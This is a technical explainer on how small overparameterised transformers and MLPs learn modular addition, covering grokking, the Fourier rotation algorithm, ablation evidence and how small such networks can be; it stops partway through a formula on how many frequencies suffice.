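# Overparameterised transformers on modular arithmetic: what they learn and how much of it can be read

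## Modular addition, the one-layer transformer and grokking

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face. Five hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 8 + 5 = 13, and 13 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 1. In general, (a + b) mod p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. Researchers who train neural networks on this problem usually choose a prime p, often 113.

The networks trained on modular addition are tiny next to a language model, but their parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, far outnumber their training examples. A network is overparameterised when it has more parameters or parts than some stated yardstick requires, and here the yardstick is the number of training examples. Classical learning theory gives little reason to expect such a network to do well on new examples, since it can memorise the training answers. Power, Burda and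 colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, proposed using small arithmetic tables to study how overparameterised networks generalise. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, call modular addition the fruit fly of the subject.

### The table as a test case

A network that learns addition mod 113 has to fill in a table with 113 rows and 113 columns, which hold 12,769 answers. The experimenter picks some entries at random for training and holds back the rest as a test. Power and colleagues compare this to solving a Sudoku. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 follows 4 or that 112 is next to 0, and the problem would be exactly as hard if the symbols were shuffled. Any trace of the numbers' order in the trained network must therefore have come from the training equations.

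Because the table is finite, a researcher can run every input and know the error rate exactly. A language model has endless possible inputs, so any account of its workings rests on a sample. The activity of any one unit in the small transformer depends only on a and b, so it too fills a 113 × 113 table that researchers can study in full. Training is also quick, taking about 21 minutes on a single graphics processor in 575-lab's independent reproduction, *Grokking on modular addition*.

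### The standard model, step by step

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained the network used here as the standard model. It is a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with one layer. It reads three tokens, "a b =", and gives its answer at the third. For a = 100 and b = 50, the right answer is 150 − 113 = 37.

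The network first converts each token into a list of 128 numbers. It looks up the lists for 100, 50 and "=" in the embedding matrix, which holds one for every symbol, and adds to each a second learned list that marks the token's position. These sums are the initial values of the residual stream, a running total at each position. Every later part of the network reads from that total and adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself.

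The next components are four attention heads, the only parts that can carry information from one position to another. At the "=" position, a head computes a score for each of the three positions and uses softmax to turn the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. It reads 32 numbers from each position, averages them with those weights, and writes the result into the stream at "=" as 128 numbers. The four heads run in parallel, and their outputs are added together. In the trained model, the "=" position receives only 0.1% to 0.4% of the weight on average, so each head divides nearly all its weight between the 100 and the 50.

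The stream at "=" now holds information about both numbers, and 512 neurons read it. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the stream's 128 values, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive or zero if it is not, a rule called ReLU. It then multiplies this output by its own list of outgoing weights and adds the products to the stream. Together, the 512 neurons form a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Some of the evidence on modular addition comes from MLPs without attention, such as those Pearce and colleagues studied.

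Last, the unembedding matrix converts the stream into 113 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the highest logit, and the margin is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong answers. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability.

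Almost everything in this chain is addition and multiplication by fixed matrices. Neel Nanda's 2022 write-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, lists three exceptions: the softmax in the heads, the multiplication of attention weights by the content the heads carry, and the cut-off in the neurons. Without them the network could only add a score that depends on a to a score that depends on b, and no such sum can pick out the right answer for every pair.

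Nanda and colleagues trained the model on 30% of the table for 40,000 epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training set, and here it is also one step because each update used the whole set. They used AdamW, a standard optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a fixed proportion at each step, here 0.1% (the learning rate times the decay setting). If the loss has no effect on a weight, decay alone halves it in about 700 steps.

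### How many parameters, for how many examples

The published matrix sizes are enough to count the parameters. The totals below are arithmetic on those sizes, not figures from the paper.

| Part | Size | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 114 symbols × 128 | 14,592 |
| Position embedding | 3 positions × 128 | 384 |
| Attention | 4 heads × 4 matrices × 32 × 128 | 65,536 |
| Into the neurons | 512 × 128, plus 512 constants | 66,048 |
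| Out of the neurons | 128 × 512, plus 128 constants | 65,664 |
| Unembedding | 113 answers × 128 | 14,464 |
| Total | | 226,688 |

The network has about 227,000 parameters. It trains on 30 per cent of the 12,769 pairs in the full table, or about 3,830, so it has roughly 59 parameters for each training example and nearly 18 for each entry in the table. The earlier network of Power and colleagues had two layers and about 400,000 parameters, excluding embeddings.

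The raw parameter count somewhat overstates the network's capacity. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the residual stream, and every matrix that touches it, without changing the network's outputs, so many different settings of the 227,000 parameters are equivalent. The count can also be compared with the size of the smallest network that could compute the table, which is a stricter yardstick than the number of training examples. Even after a generous allowance for redundancy, the network has ample room to memorise 3,830 answers, and it does so early in training.

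### The grokking curve

Power and colleagues used the word grokking, from a Robert Heinlein novel, to describe a network that fits its training examples early, does badly on held-out ones for a long time, and then gets those right too. Their best-known example is division mod 97, rather than addition, in a two-layer transformer trained on half the table. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy barely moved before step 100,000 and took nearly 1,000,000 steps to catch up. The example was deliberately extreme, as they switched off weight decay and lengthened the run to emphasise how late the improvement can begin. With larger training sets, training and held-out accuracy tended to stay close together.

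The delay between fitting the training data and generalising is shorter in the standard model. Nanda and colleagues trained it from five random starting points. Training accuracy quickly reached 100% while test accuracy stayed low, and after around 10,000 epochs test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In one run of 575-lab's reproduction, which leaves out the added constants but otherwise matches closely, the network passed 99% accuracy on its training pairs at epoch 136 and 90% on the test pairs at epoch 10,017, about 74 times as many epochs. For thousands of epochs in between, it scored near chance on the test pairs (below 1%, with 113 possible answers), so anyone judging it only by its answers at epoch 5,000 would have taken it for a lookup table.

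The delay before generalisation depends on the training settings. The one-layer model generalised at once when trained on 60% or more of the table, but with 10% or 20% it had still not generalised after 40,000 epochs. Nanda and colleagues could not produce the delay at p = 401 with 30% of the table, or about 48,000 training pairs. At p = 53, they had to raise weight decay from 1 to 5 before their models generalised at all, although 575-lab got a model to grok at the same prime with weight decay of 1 by training on half the table.

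Nanda and colleagues also report that their networks do not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (any training rule that discourages complicated solutions). The division run had no weight decay, but the two findings may not conflict. The tasks and networks differ, and the division run had hardly begun to generalise at step 100,000, long after Nanda and colleagues stopped training their main model.

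### Waves and the Fourier transform

A test accuracy curve shows when a network starts getting new sums right, but not how it computes them. To find the method, researchers use waves, because waves repeat at regular intervals, as numbers do in modular arithmetic.

If the numbers 0 to 112 are evenly spaced around a unit circle, cos(2πx/113) is the horizontal position of the number x and sin(2πx/113) is its height. After 112 the circle returns to 0, so both waves repeat. For a whole number k, called the frequency, cos(2πkx/113) completes k cycles as x runs once through the numbers. Only the frequencies 1 to 56 give different waves, because at whole-number x the cosine with frequency 113 − k has the same values as the cosine with frequency k, and the sine has the same values with the sign reversed.

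The discrete Fourier transform rewrites any list of 113 numbers f(0), …, f(112) as a sum of such waves:

f(x) = C₀ + Σ [Cₖ cos(2πkx/113) + Sₖ sin(2πkx/113)], with k running from 1 to 56.

Any list of 113 numbers can be written in exactly one way as a sum of multiples of 113 waves: a constant, 56 cosines and 56 sines. This is because there are as many waves as numbers, and any two different waves are orthogonal, meaning that their entry-by-entry products add up to zero. The coefficient Cₖ of the cosine at frequency k is 2/113 times the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the list and that cosine. Sₖ is calculated the same way with the sine. Cₖ² + Sₖ² measures how strongly frequency k features in the list, and researchers call it, up to a scale factor, the power at k. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) computes the power for single neurons. It treats a neuron's incoming weights for the first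 number as one list and those for the second as another, and adds the two powers at each frequency. A quantity that depends on both a and b has 12,769 entries and is a sum of multiples of 12,769 products, each of a wave in a and a wave in b.

Every list has a transform, so what matters is how concentrated the power is in a few frequencies. A list that is 1 at x = 20 and 0 everywhere else, like a single entry in a lookup table, has equal power at all 56 frequencies. A pure wave has values spread over all the inputs but power at only one frequency. So a network that has memorised its examples should have its power spread across many frequencies, while one that computes with waves should have most of its power at a few.

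The absence of spikes in a frequency spectrum is weaker evidence about a network's algorithm than their presence, because the spectrum depends on which waves are used in the analysis. Earlier work on multiplication mod p had found power at all frequencies, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on multiplication mod 113 and traced this spread to the choice of waves rather than to the network's algorithm. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number, so two nonzero numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. When the analysis used waves over the exponents, the embedding had power at only a few frequencies and the neurons fell into clean groups by frequency.

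### What would count as reading the network

A regular pattern in the weights might have no effect on the model's output. Researchers usually test for an effect by ablation, which means removing or replacing part of the computation and measuring the change in loss or accuracy. Zero ablation sets the part's output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over inputs, which removes information specific to each input but keeps the output at its typical level.

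When Nanda and colleagues zeroed the attention heads in the standard model, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 24.3. Spreading the probability evenly over 113 answers would give a loss of only about 4.7, so the damaged network was confidently wrong. Failure was expected, because the heads are the only route by which a and b reach the "=" position. They also ablated the direct path from the residual stream to the logits, which bypasses the neurons. Accuracy did not change. The loss nearly quadrupled under zero ablation and tripled under mean ablation, but stayed below one in a million. The path is therefore unnecessary for accuracy but does reduce the loss, if only by making correct answers more confident. Nanda and colleagues ignore it in the rest of their analysis, which is reasonable for finding the algorithm, but anyone calling a part redundant needs to say by which measure.

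A harder problem with spare capacity is that two groups of neurons may each be able to produce the answer alone. Removing either group would then leave the answer unchanged, and a researcher who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

The standard model has perfect test accuracy on nearly 9,000 held-out pairs, so it cannot merely have memorised its training set. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the rule it learned is short and readable, or spread across its 227,000 parameters in a way nobody could write down. The usual view is that the network learns a readable algorithm, which adds the numbers as angles at a handful of frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* describes this algorithm as fully reverse-engineered. Nanda is more guarded in a later review of his own write-up, where he calls the work a proof of concept and admits that even this model had "some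 details we didn't fully understand". *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), a study of two-layer MLPs, argues that showing waves can do modular addition does not explain why training would find them.

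## The rotation algorithm and the evidence for it

When the numbers 0 to 112 are arranged around a circle, adding b to a means starting at the angle for a and rotating by the angle for b. A full turn returns to the starting point, so the rotation gives the remainder without any division. Later papers call this rotation algorithm the Clock. Nanda and colleagues, who call it Fourier multiplication, found that the standard model carries it out at five frequencies at once.

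### From angles to answers

At frequency k, the angle between consecutive numbers on the circle is w = 2πk/113. The embedding matrix supplies the coordinates of a and b on this circle, (cos(wa), sin(wa)) and (cos(wb), sin(wb)). This step takes no calculation because the embedding is a lookup table that can store any values.

The attention heads and neurons then combine the two points, following the angle-sum identities of school trigonometry:

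cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Every term on the right multiplies a value that depends on a by one that depends on b, so the network needs its nonlinear parts to compute these products. The results are the coordinates of a + b on the same circle.

It remains to score each candidate answer c by how close it lies to that point:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

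For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the network can store as weights, so it can again compute the score by multiplying by a matrix. The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, that is, when c is the right answer. The logit for c is a weighted sum of these scores over the frequencies in use.

### A worked addition

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. At frequency 1 each number is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4°, from the next, so 5 sits at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. Their coordinates are (−0.22, −0.97) and (−0.90, −0.43), with the cosine first. The identities give

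cos: (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

sin: (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

to two decimals, if one carries more digits along the way. The point (−0.22, 0.97) lies at 102.9°, which is where 2 sits. At frequency 2 the steps are twice as long, and the same procedure gives a different set of scores:

| Candidate c | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
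| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Either frequency alone gives the correct answer, 2, the highest score, with a margin of 0.38. Together they give a margin of 1.60, more than twice the sum of the separate margins, because the wrong answers that score well at one frequency score badly at the other. Adding frequency 3 brings every wrong answer's score to −0.5 and the correct answer's to 3.

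### Why the network adds several frequencies

With a modulus of 113, a single frequency ranks the right answer first, but only by a small margin. At frequency 14, the answer 8 places away from the correct one scores 0.998, and the answer 16 places away scores 0.994. Nanda and colleagues show how other frequencies separate these answers from the correct one. At frequency 35, the answer 8 places away scores −0.990. The answer 16 places away still scores 0.961 at that frequency, but its score is negative at frequency 52.

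By the formula, one frequency separates the right answer from the best wrong one by a margin of about 0.0015. The standard model's five frequencies, added at equal strength, give the right answer a logit of 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, a margin of 2.4. The model's loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to a margin of roughly 15 if a single wrong answer accounts for all of it. To reach 15, the network would have to scale up a single wave nearly 10,000 times, but five waves only about six times. Weight decay penalises large weights, and any imprecision in the waves would be larger than a margin of 0.0015, so the extra frequencies are useful even though the idealised procedure would be correct with only one.

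### How neurons multiply

A ReLU neuron's cut-off does not look like a way to multiply cos(wa) by cos(wb). Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, worked the step out exactly for a simpler network, a two-layer MLP whose neurons square their input instead of cutting it off. Each neuron receives cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂), where the phases φ₁ and φ₂ shift the starting points of the two waves. Its square is

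1 + ½cos(2wa + 2φ₁) + ½cos(2wb + 2φ₂) + cos(w(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂) + cos(w(a − b) + φ₁ − φ₂)

Only the fourth term is useful. If the neuron's outgoing weight to answer c is cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂), multiplying the fourth term by that weight gives a multiple of cos(w(a + b − c)), in which the phases cancel. The other terms all keep some phase, so they largely cancel when summed over many neurons with random phases, while the useful contributions add up.

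A single neuron therefore adds poorly, and the clean wave appears only in the sum over many neurons. Gromov's formula uses every frequency, and he points out that the extra neurons in a wider network repeat the same frequencies with new phases, which improves the cancellation but adds no new features. In his trained networks, the output phase was close to φ₁ + φ₂, as the formula requires.

The same construction works with ReLU. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* proves that, for any prescribed nonzero frequencies and random phases, the probability that the network answers correctly tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows. Both results concern MLPs. In the standard model, the attention heads also do some of the multiplication, so its neurons start from a different mixture of terms.

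### The evidence in the weights and activations

Nanda and colleagues give four kinds of evidence for their reading of the standard model: periodic patterns throughout the network, the structure of the weights from neurons to answers, the behaviour of single neurons, and ablations.

The periodic patterns are the most visible evidence. The embedding matrix has appreciable power at six of 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the model use five of those six (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), called the key frequencies. The attention weights of every head and the activations of the neurons vary periodically with a and b at one of these key frequencies. Of the 12,769 wave products in the logits, only 20 are significantly large, four for each key frequency.

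Periodicity on this scale is unlikely to arise by chance, but it is also consistent with other procedures that use waves. The weights leading out of the neurons provide a more specific test. Multiplying the neurons' outgoing matrix by the unembedding matrix gives the neuron-to-logit map, a 113 × 512 table of the weights from each neuron to each answer. The table could have up to 113 independent directions but has only about ten, a cosine and a sine over the answers for each key frequency. The part of the table outside these ten directions has less than 0.55% of the table's norm, a measure of its overall size.

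The algorithm predicts what the neurons should send along each of these directions. For the cosine of frequency 14, the signal should be a multiple of cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), so the two products should have coefficients of equal size and opposite sign. The measured coefficients were 44.6 and −43.6. Across all ten directions, the predicted wave alone explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance in the signal over all pairs of inputs. This is arguably the best of the four pieces of evidence. Finding wave products proves little by itself, but the Fourier transform does not force their coefficients to match as the angle-sum identities require.

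The logits form a 113 × 113 × 113 array of about 1.44 million numbers. Nanda and colleagues explained 95% of the variance in the logits by fitting five coefficients, one for cos(w(a + b − c)) at each key frequency.

However, a close fit to the logits is not enough to identify an algorithm. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied a transformer with fixed, uniform attention, whose neurons mainly carry out a rival procedure, the Pizza algorithm. Yet the rotation formula explained 98% of the variance in that network's logits, and the Pizza formula only 86%. Smaller components in the neurons had corrected the Pizza algorithm's weak spots, which made the output look like the rotation algorithm's. Evidence that the standard model uses rotation must therefore come from its weights and activations as well as its output.

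For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), a formula in one key frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. The formula uses the sine and cosine waves in a and b at that frequency, and their products. When the researchers grouped these 433 neurons by frequency, each group's outgoing weights contained only the sine and cosine of its own frequency. For example, 44 neurons compute waves at frequency 14 and contribute to the logits at that same frequency. The model thus handles its frequencies largely in separate groups of neurons until the logits add them together.

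Nanda and colleagues found the same pattern in the other models they trained. Four more runs from different random starting points each used three or four key frequencies, though the sets differed. One used 40, 44 and 53, and another used 17, 32, 42 and 51. Two-layer transformers and models trained at moduli 53 and 109 also used sparse sets of frequencies. The researchers conclude that every model trained with weight decay that generalised uses some variation of the algorithm. However, among one-layer models trained on larger shares of the table, the formula explained between 99.0% of the logit variance, in a model trained on 70% of the pairs, and 63.9%, in one trained on 80%. The model trained on 80% used only two frequencies, 38 and 41, and answered virtually every test pair correctly, but the plain formula does not account for over a third of the variation in its output.

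### Removing frequencies and keeping them

To test whether the waves do the work, Nanda and colleagues replaced or removed parts of the standard model's computation and measured the loss:

| Change to the standard model | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with their one-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cosine and sine of w(a + b), at key frequencies, in the neurons | 0.55 × 10⁻⁷ |
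| Keep only the ten key directions of neuron activity | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.72 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the logits with the five fitted waves | 0.47 × 10⁻⁷ |

The model performs slightly better than before when only the ten directions are kept. Removing them raises its loss above 4.7, the loss it would have if it gave every answer equal probability.

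To ablate frequencies, the researchers split the logits into waves of different frequencies, set chosen frequencies to zero and recombined the rest. Removing any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss sharply, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm. When they deleted everything except 40 of the 12,769 components, the loss fell by 70%. The four other runs gave similar results. Deleting all the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and deleting everything else lowered it from about 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ to about 0.6 × 10⁻⁷.

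The 70% improvement is small in absolute terms because the loss was already tiny. If we assume for simplicity that one wrong answer accounts for all the loss, the drop amounts to an extra 1.2 logits on a margin of about 15. It does show that the discarded components were, on balance, slight interference and not a hidden second method the model relied on.

A rise in loss when a key frequency is removed need not mean wrong answers. In the ideal algorithm, any remaining frequency still ranks the right answer first. Without frequency 52, for instance, the equal-strength margin falls from 2.4 to about 0.76, which greatly reduces confidence but doesn't change the answer. Nanda and colleagues rely on the loss when they call the five key frequencies necessary components of the model. They also plot accuracy with each one removed, but they use that plot to follow the course of training.

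Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, tested accuracy more fully in a recurrent network, which reads its input one token at a time and carries a running state forward. He trained the network on 30% of the same table and found six key frequencies. Deleting any one of them from the unembedding matrix left accuracy between 99.4% and 100%. When he removed them cumulatively, accuracy was 100% with two gone, 87.3% with three, 28.3% with four, 6.2% with five and at chance with all six. That network's accuracy therefore depends on the set of frequencies much more than on any single one. These figures don't show whether the standard model would tolerate the loss of one frequency equally well, because its architecture and training differ.

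### Sparse in one basis, dense in another

Researchers often call the solution sparse, which is accurate if they specify what they are counting. The standard model uses five of 56 frequencies, ten of 113 possible directions in its neuron-to-logit map, and 20 of 12,769 wave products in its logits.

Counting the network's parts gives the opposite impression. At least 433 neurons carry those five frequencies, an average of about 87 for each. Their weights are also dense. Weights that follow cos(2π · 14c/113) are nonzero for all 113 answers c, so even a neuron with a single frequency is connected to every answer. Someone searching the raw matrices for unused connections would find almost none.

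Which description applies depends on the basis, the set of building blocks used to write the numbers. The network's weights are numbers attached to symbols and neurons. Nanda and colleagues chose to rewrite them as waves using a Fourier transform, which is not itself part of the network. That choice is natural for arithmetic on a circle, but other bases are possible, and the earlier case of multiplication shows that a poorly chosen one can make a regular network look messy.

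Some of the structure does not depend on that choice. The rank of a matrix, its number of independent directions, is the same in every basis. Rangamani measured it with a singular value decomposition, which finds a matrix's most important directions without assuming anything about waves. His recurrent network had room for 256 dimensions, but its embedding and unembedding matrices each needed only 12 to keep accuracy at 100%. The 12 directions of the unembedding matrix fell into six pairs, each dominated by a single frequency. When he varied the training share from 30% to 70%, the number of frequencies ranged from six to eight, and the rank was always twice that number. In the other matrices the directions mixed frequencies, which the Fourier description can separate.

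The choice of regularisation also affects which kind of sparsity appears. Nanda and colleagues never saw grokking in their runs with an L1 penalty, which pushes individual weights towards exactly zero. They speculate that this penalty favours networks that are sparse in neurons and therefore less sparse in frequencies, which would hinder a method that spreads its waves over many neurons. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, did lead to grokking in some runs. The resulting models spread the power in their embeddings much more evenly over the frequencies and used five to nine key frequencies, compared with two to five in one-layer models trained with weight decay at the same modulus.

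A network can use many frequencies even when each of its neurons uses only one. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a two-layer ReLU MLP with 512 neurons on the full addition table modulo 23. Each neuron learned one frequency, but together the neurons covered all 11. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports a similar result for two-layer MLPs on a generalised form of modular addition. Each neuron again learned one frequency, and all the frequencies were about equally common.

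Neurons trained on modular addition tend to learn a single frequency each, but they do not always do so. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) describes cases in which training a network with one hidden neuron does not produce a pure wave. The neuron may instead stop responding altogether or memorise one entry of the table. The standard model has 512 neurons, so these cases do not contradict what researchers observe there.

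### The algorithm and the circuit

An algorithm is a procedure, in this case adding the angles and comparing the result with each answer. A circuit is the set of heads, neurons and weights that carries out the procedure in one network. The 44 neurons at frequency 14 are part of the standard model's circuit, but the algorithm requires cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) and does not specify how many neurons compute them.

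The same algorithm can run on very different circuits. The five runs of the standard model differ in their key frequencies. Rangamani's recurrent network has no attention or ReLU, but its final state still contains cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at its six frequencies, with fitting errors between 0.3% and 1.7%. Knowing the algorithm is therefore not enough to predict which neurons to expect in another network, or how many of them one could remove.

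Deleting a frequency from the logits changes the output after every head and neuron has run, so it shows that the answer depends on that frequency but not which parts of the network produced it. Replacing 433 neurons with formulas changes the computation inside the network, so it is evidence about the circuit. But because this experiment replaces all 433 at once, it doesn't measure what any single neuron contributes or whether the others could compensate for its loss.

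### What stayed unexplained

The other 79 neurons, 15.4% of the total, fell short of the 85% threshold. Nanda and colleagues left these neurons unchanged in the replacement experiment, so the 3% rise in loss does not show that the model can do without them. The experiment that kept only the ten key directions shows that the model does not need whatever these neurons contribute outside those directions, but they may still contribute inside them. The threshold is a judgement, and a neuron just above it can have nearly 15% of its variation unaccounted for. The sixth frequency in the embedding, which the later layers hardly use, is also unexplained.

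The five fitted waves leave 5% of the logit variance unexplained. Replacing the real logits with these waves lowers the loss, so the remainder does not help the model on average, but it may not all be noise. In the fixed-attention transformers studied by Yip and colleagues, most neurons have a weaker second frequency, usually double their main one, which an analysis limited to one frequency per neuron would discard. This second frequency strengthens the right answer for exactly those input pairs where the main frequency gives only a faint signal.

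A larger gap concerns the neurons that the analysis does cover. The analysis shows that a neuron's output resembles a formula containing products, but not how a sum followed by a cut-off produces those products. Yip and colleagues argue that earlier work therefore treated the MLP as a black box, although Nanda and colleagues claimed to have fully reverse-engineered the algorithm.

Their own account treats the layer as an approximate integral. If one imagines infinitely many neurons at a given frequency, with phases φ spread evenly round the circle, their combined output is an exact multiple of the wanted wave:

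∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π.

A real network has a limited number of neurons at each frequency, and each neuron acts like one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. In the main model, with modulus 59 and four key frequencies, the difference between the neurons' sum and the true integral was 3% to 5% of the integral's typical size. The derivation depends on fixed attention, which gives the neurons a plain average of the two inputs. In the standard model, the attention weights vary with a and b, so the neurons receive a different signal and the integral does not apply without modification.

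## How large a network modular addition needs

The standard model has 512 neurons and 226,688 parameters. Whether that is more than it needs depends on the yardstick, and there are at least four in use. The most common is the number of training examples, and a stricter one is the smallest network that learns the task. Theorists tend to use the width of a known construction, meaning a set of weights that someone has written down and shown to work. One can also train a network, remove parts of it and count what it did not need. For the standard model, the answers differ widely:

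| Yardstick | What addition mod 113 requires | What the standard model has |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 3,830 examples to fit | 226,688 parameters, or 59 per example |
| Smallest network that learns the task | Unknown, though two or three neurons can compute the answers | 512 neurons |
| Width of a known construction | 448 neurons that square their input | 512 ReLU neurons, or 14% more |
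| Parts removable after training | Five key frequencies in the logits | 56 frequencies, of which 51 are removable without harm |

Parameter count and width can also give different answers about whether a network is overparameterised. The two-layer MLP that Gromov studied has 3Np parameters when it has N neurons. With 12 neurons and p = 113, it has 4,068 parameters, more than the 3,830 training examples, but too few neurons to cover the 56 frequencies in his construction even once. In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer network with 2,944 neurons to add four numbers modulo 47. That network had exactly the width their theorem requires, but only about 692,000 parameters for 2.4 million training examples.

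### The smallest network

*Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) proves that two neurons can add any fixed number of terms modulo p exactly if each neuron outputs the sine of its input. For two terms, such a network can use the rotation algorithm at a single frequency. One neuron computes sin(w(a + b)). The other adds an eighth of a turn to the angle of each number, a quarter turn in total, and so computes cos(w(a + b)). The outgoing weights then score each candidate answer as usual. At p = 113 this network has 452 parameters, about one five-hundredth of the standard model's total.

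The sine function suits modular addition because it repeats, as remainders do. For ReLU networks without first-layer biases, Huang and Li prove that adding m terms modulo p takes at least (m − p)/(p + 2) neurons. With two terms and p = 113, this bound is negative, so it doesn't exclude any network size.

Three ReLU neurons are enough to compute addition modulo 113 without using any waves. One outputs the sum s = a + b. The other two compute ReLU(s − 112) and ReLU(s − 113), and the difference between them is 0 when s is at most 112 and 1 when it is larger. Subtracting 113 times that difference from s leaves the remainder r. If the logit for answer c is 2cr − c², where −c² is a stored constant, the correct answer's logit is 1 higher than the next highest.

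But these networks were designed, not trained, and the yardstick is the smallest network that *learns* modular addition. Gromov, Rangamani, and Nanda and colleagues all found waves in their trained networks, not the subtraction method. Training may never reach a short solution even if one exists.

*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) is the closest thing to a test with small transformers. Its model has 11,856 parameters, about a nineteenth as many as the standard model. It has two layers, with 16 numbers at each position and 24 neurons per layer. Its table of 512 text symbols accounts for 8,192 of the parameters, although the arithmetic problems use only digits and a few signs. The model had already been trained on 500,000 tokens of web text, after which it could produce only incoherent sentences.

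Ootani counted a run as successful if it reached 70% accuracy on held-out problems. On addition modulo 10, with a suitable weight decay, all ten runs succeeded. A harder task, (ab + cd) mod 10, has 10,000 possible inputs, and success depended on how many of them were in the training set:

| Training examples | Successful runs | Parameters per example |
|---|---|---|
| About 800 | 0 of 10 | 15 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 10 | 6 |
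| 3,000 | 10 of 10 | 4 |

Ootani attributes the failure with 800 examples to thin coverage of the possible inputs, since the same network learned the task when trained on more of them. Testing with only 800 examples could easily have made the network seem too small. In a related experiment, a pair of networks that each learned part of a composite task succeeded in all ten runs, while a single network failed in all ten with the same amount of data.

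The study does not settle the smallest size for p = 113, because its moduli go no higher than 10. Its network is also large relative to the number of sums it has to learn. Addition modulo 10 has only 100 sums, so the network has 119 parameters per sum, compared with 18 in the standard model. Ootani also found no circle of digits in the embedding. The successful networks' outputs were more periodic, but Ootani points out that this is partly true by definition, because correct modular addition is periodic.

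The smallest network that works would probably have to be defined by its success rate over many runs. Ootani changed only the number of processor threads, which alters the order in which the computer adds numbers and therefore the rounding. As a result, 49 of 300 runs switched between success and failure, but the overall success rate did not detectably change.

### How many frequencies

A single frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but only by a small margin. At frequency 14, the second-highest score goes to the answer that is off by 8, because moving 8 places advances the wave by 14 × 8 = 112 of the 113 steps in a full turn. With all five key frequencies at equal strength, the answer off by 8 scores only about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer, and the second-highest score goes to the answer off by 16.

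The following margins come from the rotation formula, adding the standard model's key frequencies one at a time:

| Frequencies | Right answer | Best wrong answer | Margin | Margin as share of right answer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.0015 | 0.15% |
| 14, 35 | 2 | 1.96 | 0.045 | 2% |
| 14, 35, 41 | 3 | 2.33 | 0.67 | 22% |
| 14, 35, 41, 42 | 4 | 3.24 | 0.76 | 19% |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 5 | 2.59 | 2.41 | 48% |
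| All 56 | 56 | −0.5 | 56.5 | 101% |

The last column matters most, because a network can always enlarge its margin by scaling up its weights. Going from one frequency to five makes the share about 300 times larger, while adding the other 51 only doubles it. The gain also depends on which frequency is added. Frequency 42 adds little to the three before it, because the answer that is wrong by 16 scores high at frequency 42 too (0.94).

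McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, give a general rule for how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network picks m frequencies at random and uses them at equal strength. With probability at least ρ, the margin will be more than a share δ of the right answer's score if

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

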